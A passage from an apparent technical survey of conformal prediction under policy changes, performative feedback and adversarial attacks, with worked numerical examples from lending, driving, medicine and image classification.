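3. For a cap β, define a capped policy whose probabilities are proportional to the smaller of π(a | x) and β · π₀(a | x).
4. Estimate the capped policy's risk from the calibration cases. Each case has a loss ℓᵢ and a weight wᵢ, the capped policy's probability for the recorded action divided by the safe policy's. If B is the largest possible loss and w_max the largest possible weight, the condition is

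   (Σ wᵢℓᵢ + w_max · B)/(Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ α.

5. Start with the smallest cap, which gives the safe policy, and raise it until the condition fails. Keep the last cap that passed.
6. Draw actions from the capped policy by rejection sampling.

The term w_max · B allows for the new case, as in conformal risk control.

| Cap | Share of cases using action B | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 or less | 10% | 2.9% |
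| 1 | 20% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 33% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 43% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 6 or more | 60% | 12.4% |

An operator who knew the true failure rates would set the cap to 3.6 for a 10% limit. With the log of 1,000 cases, the method stops at about 3.3, where the agent uses action B in 45% of cases and fails in 9.6% of all cases. With a log of only 100 cases, in which A failed once in 90 cases and B failed twice in 10, the allowance for the new case matters more. The cap is then about 1.9, and the agent uses B in 32% of cases.

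Rejection sampling applies the cap without retraining either policy. The agent draws an action from the optimised policy and always takes it if it is A. With a cap of 3.3, the agent takes B with probability 3.3 × 0.1/0.6 = 55% and otherwise draws again, so B makes up the required 45% of the actions taken. The procedure also works for long sequences, where there are too many possible actions to list them all and rescale their probabilities.

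The direction of the search matters because risk may not rise steadily with the cap when there are many actions. Suppose the estimated risks at three increasing caps are 8%, 12% and 9%, and the limit is 10%. A search starting from the highest cap would accept the third, whose estimate may be low by chance. The search starting from the lowest cap stops at the first because the second exceeds the limit.

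Prinster and colleagues prove that, with exact weights, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, relative to its size, when one calibration case replaces another. With losses of 0 or 1, a limit of 10% and an average change of 2%, the bound is 11.8%. In the example with 1,000 cases, a single extra failure of B in place of a success would lower the cap from 3.3 to 3.0, or by about 9%. Exchanges that involve only A matter far less. The operator therefore gets a guarantee slightly above the stated limit, and needs to know ε to say by how much.

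In later rounds, the calibration data come from several earlier policies, and the exact weights are again intractable. The researchers treat the data as draws from one mixture of those policies and estimate the largest weight from samples, but the theorem doesn't cover either approximation.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible logs. If the log of 1,000 cases happened to contain only 15 failures of B, the method would release the full optimised policy, which fails in 12.4% of cases. Seldonian algorithms, an older family of methods, address this by accepting a policy only if the data show with high probability that it meets the limit. They are more conservative and certify the policies they return, but unlike the cap, they can't make someone else's unsafe policy usable by restraining it.

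### Results on medical answers, data collection and sequence design

The first of the researchers' three main experiments tests searching from the safe end while the policy stays fixed. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, answered about 4,850 medical questions, and its answers were split into individual claims. The system removed claims with confidence below a threshold, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. A stricter threshold can increase this loss. If an answer has one false claim with 90% confidence and two true ones with 70%, raising the threshold to 80% increases the false share from a third to 100%.

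The researchers tried 20 limits on the average false share, from 0.5% to 10%, with 25 random splits of the data. Their method met every limit. It retained at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. The first alternative is the pessimistic correction, which makes each answer's loss monotone separately. The second, Learn Then Test, is more cautious because it gives a high-probability guarantee.

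This is good evidence that the method works in practice, but the theorem offers little support for it here because it requires each loss to change gradually with the threshold, and the share of false claims jumps whenever a claim is dropped. Without such conditions the guarantee can fail, and the researchers construct a case in which the expected loss is 1.5 times the limit. In addition, a language model decided which claims were false by comparing them with reference answers, so the results measure how well the claims agreed with those answers in that model's judgment.

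The second experiment applied policy control to active learning, in which an agent chooses which records a model learns from. It used data on robot arm movements, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. The agent started with 48 records and chose ten more, favouring those its model was most uncertain about. The researchers marked many records with unusual combinations of features as infeasible and set a 20% cap on choosing them. The capped policy stayed within this limit on all three datasets while its predictions improved. In some cases, its prediction error was lower than the uncapped policy's.

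That last result depends partly on the design of the test. Infeasible records had noisier labels, so avoiding them also gave the model better data. A cap could slow learning in an application where the forbidden cases are the most informative.

In the third experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial task that imitates protein design. Some pairs of neighbouring symbols made a sequence infeasible. Training the model on improvements found by a genetic algorithm produced the safe policy, and 20 rounds of preference training then made the model riskier. Without policy control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly exceeded 80%. Policy control kept that share near the chosen limit while scores still improved. With limits above 60%, the results were slightly better than without control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

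A limit of 60% makes sense when a failure wastes only one trial, but results at that limit are little evidence of how the method would perform in applications that can tolerate only rare failures. Another test, with a limit of 40%, compared the method with a standard optimiser that learns the constraint from data. The standard optimiser exceeded the limit at all three settings of its randomness. With the cap, violations stayed well below 40% and the results were as good or better. All the policy control tests used artificial constraints, so they show that the mechanism works but not how it performs when a violation causes real harm.

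### What the operator has to know

The method needs a safe starting policy, which can be any existing policy whose average loss is within the limit. The operator has to know from another source that the policy meets this limit, because the method falls back on that policy when no bolder one passes.

The starting policy also determines what the agent can try. If it never uses action B, no cap will allow B, since any multiple of zero is zero. If it uses B with probability 1 in 1,000, a log of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no use of B. Suppose A failed in 1% of the logged cases. With exact weights and a 10% limit, the method then allows B in about 9% of cases, and the total failure rate would stay at about 10% even if B always failed. The next 1,000 cases would include about 90 uses of B, enough for a much better estimate. The agent can therefore explore an action cautiously, provided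 the starting policy occasionally tries it.

The guarantee requires that the agent's action probabilities can be computed. A language model assigns a computable probability to any sequence it generates, so the sequence experiment met this condition, but the optimiser that Stanton and colleagues studied did not. Operators can estimate missing ratios, but Prinster and colleagues warn that estimation errors void the guarantee.

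The method is harder to apply to runs with many steps, because it assumes that both policies face the same distribution of situations, and an early action can change the situations that follow. An operator can avoid this problem by treating the whole run as one action, but then the ratios from each step multiply. If the safe policy uses B 10% of the time at each of five steps and the optimised policy uses it 60% of the time, a run that uses B at every step has a ratio of 6⁵ = 7,776. Such a run occurs once in 100,000 runs of the safe policy, so a log of ordinary size will almost never contain one.

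These weights, like other density-ratio weights, cannot correct for a change in the outcomes themselves. If B's failure rate rises from 20% to 30% after calibration, the policy that uses B in 45% of cases fails 14.1% of the time instead of 9.6%. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such changes and recalibrating when they occur.

**Observable losses.** The log has to record failures reliably for every action. Suppose operators notice all of A's failures but only half of B's. B appears to fail 10% of the time instead of 20%, and the estimated risk of the full optimised policy is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4%. With 1,000 cases, the method would release the policy under a 10% limit, although it actually fails in 12.4% of cases. Recording more cases in the same way would not correct this. The operator would have to audit a random sample of B's apparent successes for missed failures.

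## When people and surroundings react to the decisions

Conformal policy control assumes that an action's results do not depend on the policy that chose it. But pedestrians walk differently in front of a fast car, and loan applicants rearrange their finances to meet a bank's criteria. Reweighting old cases cannot correct for such reactions, because the old cases do not show how people respond to the new policy.

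### The circle between plan and pedestrian

The tube planner can calibrate its tube once, from recorded walks, if the pedestrian ignores the car. But if the pedestrian reacts to the car, the tube and the plan depend on each other, because the tube's radius determines the car's route, the route changes how the pedestrian walks, and the new walks require a different radius.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with this by updating the route in steps and allowing for the reaction to each step in advance:

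1. Start with a radius large enough to be safe, and plan a route for it.
2. Drive this route many times, record the walks, and compute the radius q that suits them.
3. Bound how far a change of route could move the pedestrian. The bound is a constant β times the largest change in the car's controls at any moment.
4. Choose a new radius that is at least q plus this bound, plan a route for it, and return to step 2.

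With 1,000 walks and a 90% target, q is the 939th smallest of the walks' largest prediction errors. Using the 939th instead of the 900th makes q large enough in at least 95% of calibration samples.

Step 4 is still circular, because the bound depends on the new route and the new route depends on the new radius. The planner can search for a radius that satisfies the condition. It can also use a second constant, which limits how much the controls change per metre of radius. The product of the two constants, κ, says how many metres the pedestrian can move for each metre of change in the radius. The condition becomes

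r_new ≥ q + κ · |r_new − r_old|.

If q is smaller than the old radius, the smallest solution is r_new = (q + κ · r_old)/(1 + κ). With an old radius of 2 metres, q = 0.8 and κ = 0.25, the new radius is 1.04 metres. This is q plus 0.24 metres to allow for the pedestrian's reaction to the 0.96-metre reduction in the radius.

The guarantee holds for each update separately if the first radius is safe, the constants are large enough and the planner finds an acceptable route. It weakens over a long series because each update has a 5% chance of an unlucky calibration sample. After 20 updates, the union bound no longer ensures that all the radii were valid.

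The radius has to settle for the method to be efficient, though not for it to be safe. Suppose the radius is one metre from the value that calibration would return unchanged. The right radius for the current route can then differ from that value by κ metres, and the allowance for the next change can add another κ. When the tube has to grow, the update also divides the total by 1 − κ. Apart from sampling error, the deviation therefore shrinks if 2κ/(1 − κ) is below 1, that is, if κ is below 1/3.

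In a simulation, a pedestrian moved away from a car, but the prediction of the pedestrian's path ignored this reaction. When the tube around the predicted path was recalibrated after each update with an allowance for the reaction, its radius settled at about 0.78 and coverage stayed at the 90% target. Without the allowance, coverage was close to zero in the early rounds and recovered only when the radius stopped changing. Two methods that calibrated only once used a radius of about 0.54. Their routes scored better on the planning objective, but almost none of the pedestrian's walks stayed inside their tubes.

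A second test, with one drone flying among five others, is weaker evidence. The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.8 after one update and to about 1 after five, and the drone made better progress towards its goal. But the test used κ = 0.6, for which the theorem does not guarantee convergence. There were no collisions with any of the methods, because the other drones had learned to avoid the test drone. The researchers also computed a radius for each of the five other drones and used the largest, which gives 90% coverage for each drone but not for all five together.

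### A separate error bound for each region

In *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) use a neural network to predict how a pedestrian will respond, based on the car's planned controls and the current positions. They assume that a new policy changes which situations occur but not the distribution of prediction errors in any given situation.

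The method divides the situations into regions and calibrates each one separately. Within a region, some situations may still be more or less common under the new policy than in the calibration data. To allow for this, the method relies on the assumption that the error distributions of two situations differ by at most a constant L_R times the distance between the situations. In a region of diameter Δ, the shift therefore reduces coverage by at most L_R · Δ, so the method lowers the error target by that amount.

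With a 10% error target, L_R = 0.2 and a region diameter of 0.25, the method calibrates for a 5% error to leave room for the shift. With a diameter of 0.5, the shift alone could account for the full 10%. Smaller regions require much more data. If ten numbers describe a situation, halving the diameter creates about 1,000 times as many regions, and each needs its own calibration cases.

Unlike the stepwise method, this one lets the car use existing recordings instead of driving each new route many times. But the guarantee covers each moment separately, not the whole trip. The proof also treats the region as given, although the planner chooses its controls partly by the size of the error bounds and may therefore favour regions whose bounds are too small by chance. In driving simulations, Wang and colleagues report success rates above 99.5% and higher average speeds than with the comparison methods.

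### Retraining until the system settles

Predictions that influence what they predict are called performative. Many organisations handle this by retraining, which means they repeatedly deploy a predictor, collect the resulting data and train a new predictor on them. The process is at equilibrium when retraining returns the predictor already in use. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) ask what coverage is possible at this equilibrium.

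Let D(f) be the distribution of cases when predictor f is in use. The sensitivity L limits how fast this distribution changes:

total variation distance between D(f) and D(g) ≤ L · (distance between f and g).

In their lending example, a bank lends to applicants whose credit score, between 0 and 1, is at least θ. Receiving a loan changes an applicant's probability of default by λ, for example because it adds to their debts. Moving the threshold affects only applicants whose scores lie between the old and new thresholds. If the density of scores is at most B, then L = λB. With λ = 0.2 and B = 3, L is 0.6. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.65 then affects at most 3 × 0.05 = 15% of applicants and changes the distribution by at most 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

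By the coverage transfer theorem, if a developer deploys a predictor within a distance ε of equilibrium and calibrates it on fresh data, its coverage under the equilibrium distribution is at least 1 − α − Lε. This is the basic bound for distribution shift, since the data distributions under this predictor and at equilibrium differ by at most Lε. With L = 0.6, ε = 0.05 and a 90% target, coverage is at least 87%.

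Getting close to equilibrium takes more data when feedback is strong. Suppose a bank charges more interest when it forecasts more defaults, and the extra interest causes some of them. If it forecasts a rate θ, the actual rate is a + Lθ, so the two match at the equilibrium a/(1 − L). With a = 10% and L = 0.5, the equilibrium is 20%. If the bank overestimates a by one percentage point, it calculates 22%. With a = 2% and L = 0.9, the equilibrium is also 20%, but the same mistake leads it to calculate 30%.

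Feedback therefore multiplies errors by 1/(1 − L). Halving a statistical error takes four times as much data, so the data needed grows with 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method with informative sets can improve on this rate in the worst case. For well-behaved losses, a method that averages the later rounds of retraining achieves it up to logarithmic factors. Their more general method needs up to 1/(1 − L)³ times as much data, or 1,000 times at L = 0.9.

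### Why strong feedback rules out a uniform guarantee

If the sensitivity L is 1 or more, no method with finite data can guarantee both coverage at equilibrium and informative sets in every environment with that sensitivity. A method's sets are informative if they sometimes exclude at least one outcome.

The proof uses two environments that look almost the same. In the first, the default rate is one percentage point above the forecast, up to a maximum of 99%. In the second, it is one point below, down to a minimum of 1%. Retraining moves the forecast to 99% in the first environment and to 1% in the second. With a 90% target, the only informative set with enough coverage is {default} in the first and {no default} in the second. But at any forecast, the two default rates differ by at most two points, which is too little to detect with a small sample. For larger samples, the proof uses a smaller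 difference.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds uniformly over all these environments, but it does not rule out success in each one individually. In the version with one-point differences, about 6,800 cases at a forecast of 50% are enough to tell the environments apart with 95% reliability. L is only an upper limit on sensitivity, so an environment with a sensitivity of 0.3 counts among those with L = 1. A bank that can show only that its sensitivity is at most 1.2 may therefore still have a solvable problem.

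The bank can also stop retraining. Once people have finished reacting to the current predictor, calibrating on fresh cases gives ordinary 90% coverage for the next ones, whatever the value of L. This holds only if the new prediction sets do not change the bank's decisions, because a change would make people react again.

Calibrated probabilities are easier to achieve than informative sets. Mahrous and Di Pietro cite a proof by Perdomo (2025) that forecasts can be calibrated across many subgroups however strongly people react. The proof doesn't contradict their own result, because calibration only requires probabilities to match frequencies, while an informative set has to exclude at least one outcome.

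Retraining can also settle when feedback is strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies outcomes whose average is s + βf, where s does not depend on the model and f is the prediction. With β = 1.5, ordinary retraining diverges. Adding a penalty for large predictions can make each new prediction (s + 1.5f)/2, where f is the previous prediction, and retraining then settles at 2s. The actual average is then 4s, twice the prediction. Conformal prediction can still use fresh data to build valid sets around these inaccurate predictions.

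Mahrous and Di Pietro tested their theory mainly in simulations. The number of cases needed to keep excess misses below 2 percentage points closely followed the formula 107/(1 − L)² + 97. Raising L from 0 to 0.5 therefore increases the requirement from about 200 cases to 525. This is a factor of 2.6 rather than 4, because 97 of the cases are needed regardless of feedback. In another simulation, as L approached 1, the method more often returned sets containing every outcome, even with 300,000 cases.

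The paper also reports a simulation, based on real credit data, in which applicants manipulate their features. As manipulation increased, prediction sets calibrated on pre-deployment data fell well below 90% coverage, while the new method stayed close to that target but produced wider intervals. The old method never received post-deployment data, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of reaching equilibrium from the benefit of fresh calibration data.

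### Limiting the risk in every round

Coverage at equilibrium does not protect the people who encounter the system before it settles. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, instead limit the expected loss in every round. They leave the model unchanged and adjust one number λ, where a higher value means more caution. The system starts at a setting with no loss. After each round, it chooses the lowest new λ for which

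average loss + margin for sampling error + τ · (λ_old − λ_new) ≤ α.

The average loss is calculated on the latest data as if the new setting had been used. The last term allows for people's reaction. For this, τ must be at least as large as γ, the rate at which the distribution of losses changes with λ. Suppose the limit is 10%, the sampling margin is 2 percentage points and τ is 0.5. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.9 adds 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percentage points, so the average loss on the latest data may be at most 3%.

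With a chosen probability, every setting in the series keeps the average loss within the limit, and the last setting is not much more cautious than necessary. Unlike coverage at equilibrium, this result needs no equilibrium and covers the whole transition. It limits an average loss instead of guaranteeing that a set contains the truth. A developer could limit miscoverage by counting each miss as a loss of 1, but the theorem assumes that the loss changes continuously with λ.

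The experiment simulated automatic credit approval. Applicants lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 if that brought them within the limit for approval. The method met its target loss of 30% whenever τ was large enough for the theorem to apply, and also for some smaller values. Larger values of τ required more rounds. The target is lenient because half of the applicants in the data had a serious delinquency, and a loss of 30% means that the system automatically approved 60% of those applicants.

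### Accurate predictions that do harm

A system can also settle in a state where its predictions are accurate but its decisions are bad. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Because palliative radiotherapy has side effects, a hospital wants to give it to fewer end-stage cancer patients. The hospital decides to treat only those with a good predicted chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prognosis, but they also benefit most from radiotherapy.

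With invented numbers and two groups of equal size, this could look as follows.

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Survival when everyone is treated | 60% | 40% |
| Original forecast | 60% | 40% |
| Survival when only patients with forecasts above 50% are treated | 60% | 25% |
| Forecast after retraining | 60% | 25% |

Using the model reduces average survival from 50% to 42.5%, yet the model now appears better at telling survivors from the others. The probability that a patient who survives had a higher forecast than one who does not, counting ties as half, rises from 60% to 68%. A calibration check reveals a change, because only 25% of the patients with a forecast of 40% survive. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model, the forecasts become accurate again and the harmful policy stays. The result is an equilibrium in the sense used above, and prediction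 sets calibrated there would have valid coverage.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, the treatment decisions based on it have not improved outcomes. In each patient group, the forecast equals the outcome rate under both the old policy and the new one, so the rate did not change. Wherever the treatment changed, the change must therefore have had no effect on the outcome.

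The theorem assumes a single yes/no feature and one treatment, which the hospital previously gave to everyone or to no one. It also assumes that the new policy treats patients whose forecast exceeds a threshold and that the mix of patients stays the same. With more features, a treatment could help some patients and harm others with the same forecast, without affecting calibration. Even then, the average outcome stays the same if the mix of forecasts is unchanged and the model is calibrated before and after the policy change, because the average outcome equals the average forecast both times.

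The researchers conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, but this is too strong if the treatment has drawbacks that the predicted outcome does not include. If a model identified patients whose survival radiotherapy would not affect, doctors could spare them the side effects, and the model would remain perfectly calibrated for survival.

When a monitored model guides treatment, it can lose calibration because the treatment works, and stable calibration is not evidence that patients benefit. Suppose a model forecasts a 40% risk of heart attack for some patients, the hospital treats everyone above 30%, and treatment halves the risk. Only 20% of these patients then have a heart attack, so the forecast is no longer calibrated. Retraining on the new data would lower their forecast to 20%, so the hospital would stop treating them and their risk would return to 40%.

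The direction of the error is more informative than its size. If nothing else has changed, fewer heart attacks than forecast suggest a benefit, and more suggest harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen groups of care providers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other providers' patients. They also recommend models that predict the outcome under each treatment. Such a forecast, for example 40% without treatment and 20% with it, stays valid when the hospital changes its policy.

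### Can the strength of the reaction be measured?

Every guarantee in this section that allows for a change in behaviour needs a limit, L, on how strongly people or surroundings react. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating L from pilot deployments. Suppose the bank tries thresholds of 0.60 and 0.65 on 1,000 applicants each, and about 20% default. The difference between the two default rates has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Dividing by the 0.05 difference between the thresholds gives a standard error of 0.36 for L, so an estimate of 0.6 could not rule out a value above 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 12,800 applicants per threshold. Even then, opposite changes in different groups can cancel out in the overall default rate, and L has to hold for all pairs of thresholds, not just the two in the pilot.

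L also depends on the units. If the bank expresses credit scores on a scale from 0 to 100, all distances become 100 times larger and L falls from 0.6 to 0.006, even though the bank lends as before. The critical value of 1 makes sense in the default-rate examples because L is the share of a forecast error that remains after one round of retraining. For a lending threshold, the bank would have to measure that share directly.

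Hardt shows how to calculate the strength of feedback, and where predictions will settle, from two rounds of retraining when the feedback is linear and constant. Suppose a video platform's predicted watch time goes from 10 minutes to 14 and then to 16. The second change is half the first, so the feedback strength is 0.5 and the prediction will settle at 18 minutes. The calculation ignores sampling noise, and it fails if viewers' habits change between the rounds.

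Performative risk control has the same difficulty. Li and colleagues acknowledge that γ is typically unknown and suggest using knowledge of the application to choose τ. They could check γ in their experiment because they had programmed the applicants' reaction.

For the car, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive the response bound from limits on how strongly each agent's motion depends on the other's, but this bound can grow exponentially with the length of the trip. In their simulation, the formula allows a change of 0.1 in the car's velocity to move the pedestrian by about 19 distance units, even if the two always keep the required distance, although the repulsion cannot move the pedestrian more than 5 units in the whole run. They therefore suggest estimating the bound from the reactions to routes planned for several different radii. But on a real road, this would mean driving routes with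 small radii before anyone knows that they are safe.

Such estimates also assume that reactions change gradually. Wang and colleagues point out that a pedestrian at an intersection may switch abruptly from yielding to crossing. Tests at a few speeds can miss the switch, because the pedestrian's behaviour may hardly vary on either side of it.

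## When an adversary adapts to the uncertainty estimate

Unlike a pedestrian reacting to a car, an adversary is trying to make the system's predictions fail. An adversary's past behaviour is therefore a poor guide to the next attack, and a defence has to cover the worst change the adversary could make.

That change depends on what the adversary controls. Someone who alters an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, can push the score of the true outcome above the threshold, while someone who alters the calibration data can lower the threshold itself. With a language model, an adversary can instead change the other text that the model reads alongside the question. An attack on the calibration data happens before the threshold is set, but someone who alters inputs may already know the model and the threshold and can fit each change to them.

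### Raising the threshold

Suppose that no permitted change to an input can raise any outcome's score by more than M. Adding M to the threshold then restores coverage:

1. Without an attack, the score of the true outcome is at or below the threshold τ with probability at least 1 − α.
2. An attack raises this score by at most M.
3. Whenever the original score is at or below τ, the attacked score is therefore at or below τ + M, and the larger set contains the truth.

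*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) credits this defence to Gendler and colleagues. The defence works even if the adversary knows the threshold, because step 2 covers every permitted change. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same argument when a controller's own policy changes the scores, much as the pedestrian planner enlarged its radius to allow for pedestrians' reactions.

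In the triage example, the hospital used a threshold of 0.62, releasing patients with an estimated event probability below 0.38 and flagging those above 0.62. With M = 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.72, so the hospital releases only patients below 0.28, flags only those above 0.72, and reviews everyone in between. If M is 0.38 or more, it reviews everyone.

Some adversaries may want to make the prediction sets larger. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that does this without knowing the threshold. Coverage guarantees do not rule it out, because a larger set is no less likely to contain the truth. Raising the threshold doesn't help, so Bao and colleagues train the model to resist the attack.

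A similar correction protects the calibration data. If an adversary can replace k of the calibration scores, each position in the sorted list shifts by at most k places. With 99 cases and three corrupted scores, the 93rd smallest score is at least as high as the 90th smallest original one, so using it keeps coverage at 90%. With ten corrupted scores, the required position would be 100, which is past the end of the list, so the set would have to contain every outcome. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) covers adversaries who can alter calibration inputs only slightly, and bounds the resulting change in each score.

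### Finding M

Ordinary neural networks can react strongly to changes that people cannot see, so M is hard to bound. Randomised smoothing deals with this by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the scores. Noisy copies of two nearly identical photographs look much alike, so their average scores cannot differ much. Let r be the attack size, the square root of the summed squares of all changes to the input, and let σ be the standard deviation of Gaussian noise. For scores between 0 and 1,

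Φ⁻¹(average score after the attack) ≤ Φ⁻¹(average score before) + r/σ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On this transformed scale, M is r/σ. With r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, a threshold of 0.62 on the average score rises to Φ(0.31 + 0.5) = 0.79.

The drawback is the amount of computation. Early versions needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each input to give reasonably small sets. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reduced this to roughly 200 by using a quantile of the noisy scores instead of their average.

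Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, avoid the noise by building networks whose output never changes by more than the input does. If the score changes by at most L_s times the change in the network's output, then M = L_s · r. For their score, L_s = 1/(4T), where T controls how sharply the score responds. With T = 0.1 and r = 0.02, L_s is 2.5 and M is 2.5 × 0.02 = 0.05. The network runs only once per input, but the method does not give useful bounds for most existing networks.

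In some applications, M can be zero. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) proposes computing the score from a representation of network traffic that stays the same under every change the attacker can make. Coverage is then exactly what it would be without an attack. However, the score leaves out any information in the features the attacker controls.

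*Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) proposes a weaker guarantee, requiring coverage only for most random changes. This suits sensor noise better than an adversary, who would look for the rare harmful change.

### One noisy copy per case

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, add noise only once to each calibration case and once to the new case. They do not bound the score. Instead they bound the probability, over the noise, that the set contains the truth. If this probability is β for the original input, then after an attack it is at least

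c(β) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ).

With r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, a probability of 90% falls no lower than 78%. To keep 90% coverage under attack, the developer therefore calibrates for 96.3%.

The probability β differs between cases, and the 90% is only its average. The bound still holds for the average because c is convex, so the average of c(β) is at least c of the average β. For example, if β is 100% for half of the cases and 80% for the others, the two groups have coverage of at least 100% and 63% after the attack. The average of these is 82%, which is above the bound of 78%.

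The guarantee holds only if the adversary chooses the change before the system draws the noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that an adversary can break coverage if the noise stays fixed. The guarantee also covers only one draw, so if a person can resubmit a case and keep the set they prefer, coverage can fail even without an attack.

The table gives results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 possible labels, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage is measured on images without an attack, so it is above the target to allow for the drop an attack could cause.

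| Method | Attack size | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with 1,024 noisy copies, tested by Massena and colleagues | 0.02 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | 0.02 | 97.4% | 111 |
| One noisy copy | 0.06 | 92.1% | 14 |
| One noisy copy | 0.25 | 96.4% | 34 |
| One noisy copy | 0.50 | 98.9% | 98 |
| One noisy copy | 0.75 | 99.8% | 275 |
| One noisy copy | 1.00 | 100% | 1,000 |

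The networks differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of the methods. Still, a method that works with any network has the advantage that it can use a more accurate one. A single noisy copy gave sets about as small as the quantile method did with 64 to 128 copies. With a large image model, processing 1,000 images took 33 seconds with one copy, compared with 71 minutes with 128.

These attacks are very small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attack of size 0.25 on a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels can change every colour value by only about a sixth of one brightness level out of 255. Even protection against attacks this small leaves few decisive sets, since only 8% contained at most one label.

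More protection also requires more calibration data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the average set grew from 3.7 labels at an attack size of 0.25 to all ten at 0.75, because the experiment had too few calibration cases for the larger attack. Under the formula, the developer has to calibrate for 99.7% coverage at 0.75, which takes about 370 cases, and the experiment used only about 200.

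The same idea can protect a decision directly. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) considers a system that either approves a prediction or abstains, and limits how often it approves a prediction that an attack has changed. With a limit of 5% and an attack size of 0.14, the system approved 56% of ImageNet images using one evaluation per image for the check. A conventional certificate approved 70% but needed 1,950 evaluations per image. The limit is a share of all images, so an attack could have changed up to 9% of the approved predictions. The limit doesn't count predictions that were already wrong before the attack.

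### Certifying the coverage that remains

An operator may prefer to keep the ordinary, smaller sets and find out how much an attack could reduce coverage. Massena and colleagues take fresh labelled cases and compute the highest score that an attack of a given size could give the true outcome. They then take the share of cases in which this score stays at or below the ordinary threshold and subtract a margin for sampling error, which gives a lower bound on coverage under such an attack.

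Suppose 4,200 of 5,000 fresh cases (84%) pass. The certified coverage is then about 81% at 99.99% confidence, so an action that is acceptable for every outcome in the set fails in at most 19% of cases under attack. The margin is large enough for the bounds to hold at all attack sizes at once, so the operator can compare sizes without further correction.

The bound must be estimated from fresh cases. Massena and colleagues found that two earlier papers had estimated it from the same calibration data that set the threshold, which made those papers' proofs invalid.

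### Calibrating on attacked data

A developer can also attack the calibration cases and compute the threshold from the resulting scores. If the real attack has the same form and strength, the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable again, and the usual guarantee applies.

In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) derive, for weak attacks, an approximate range of attack strengths over which coverage stays within a chosen tolerance. Calibrating on stronger attacks moves this range upwards without changing its width. The range is narrower if the model is more sensitive to changes in the input or if more scores lie near the threshold.

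Attack strength is the largest change to any colour value, in steps of 1/255. With an image classifier trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and calibrated at strength 8, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% for attacks of strength 4 to 10. After calibration at strength 16, coverage stayed within the same limits for attacks of strength 13 to 18. But the prediction sets contained about eight of the ten labels, so they were of little use for decisions.

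Training the model on attacked images made the sets much smaller. All models below were calibrated at strength 8, with a 90% target.

| Strength of attacks in training | Coverage at strength 2 | At strength 8 | At strength 14 | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.9–8.0 |
| 4 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.3–4.4 |
| 8 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.7–3.0 |
| 12 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.1–1.2 |
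| 16 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.3–1.8 |

In the last two rows, coverage rises as the attack gets stronger. Qian and Xing's theory predicts the reverse, though they conclude that the results agree with it. They used the same simple one-step attack in training and testing, so the heavily trained models probably learned to recognise that attack at high strength. Calibrating for a strong attack did not protect these models against a weak one. The method also offers no guarantee against a different attack of the same strength, whereas a valid M covers every attack up to a given size.

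### When the question stays the same but the scores move

Changes to the text around a question have no natural size, so it is unclear what M should cover. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) studied four open-weight language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They calibrated the prediction sets on the answers each model gave alone. When the models read unanimous wrong answers from other models, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. It rose to about 94% when the other answers were mixed or unanimously correct.

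Hu and Su call this a score-mechanism shift. The questions are the same, but the model now gives the correct answer a different score. Coverage falls by the net share of cases in which that score crosses the threshold. In one run, the correct answer dropped out of the set in 19.8% of cases and entered it in 3.2%, so coverage fell by 16.6 percentage points.

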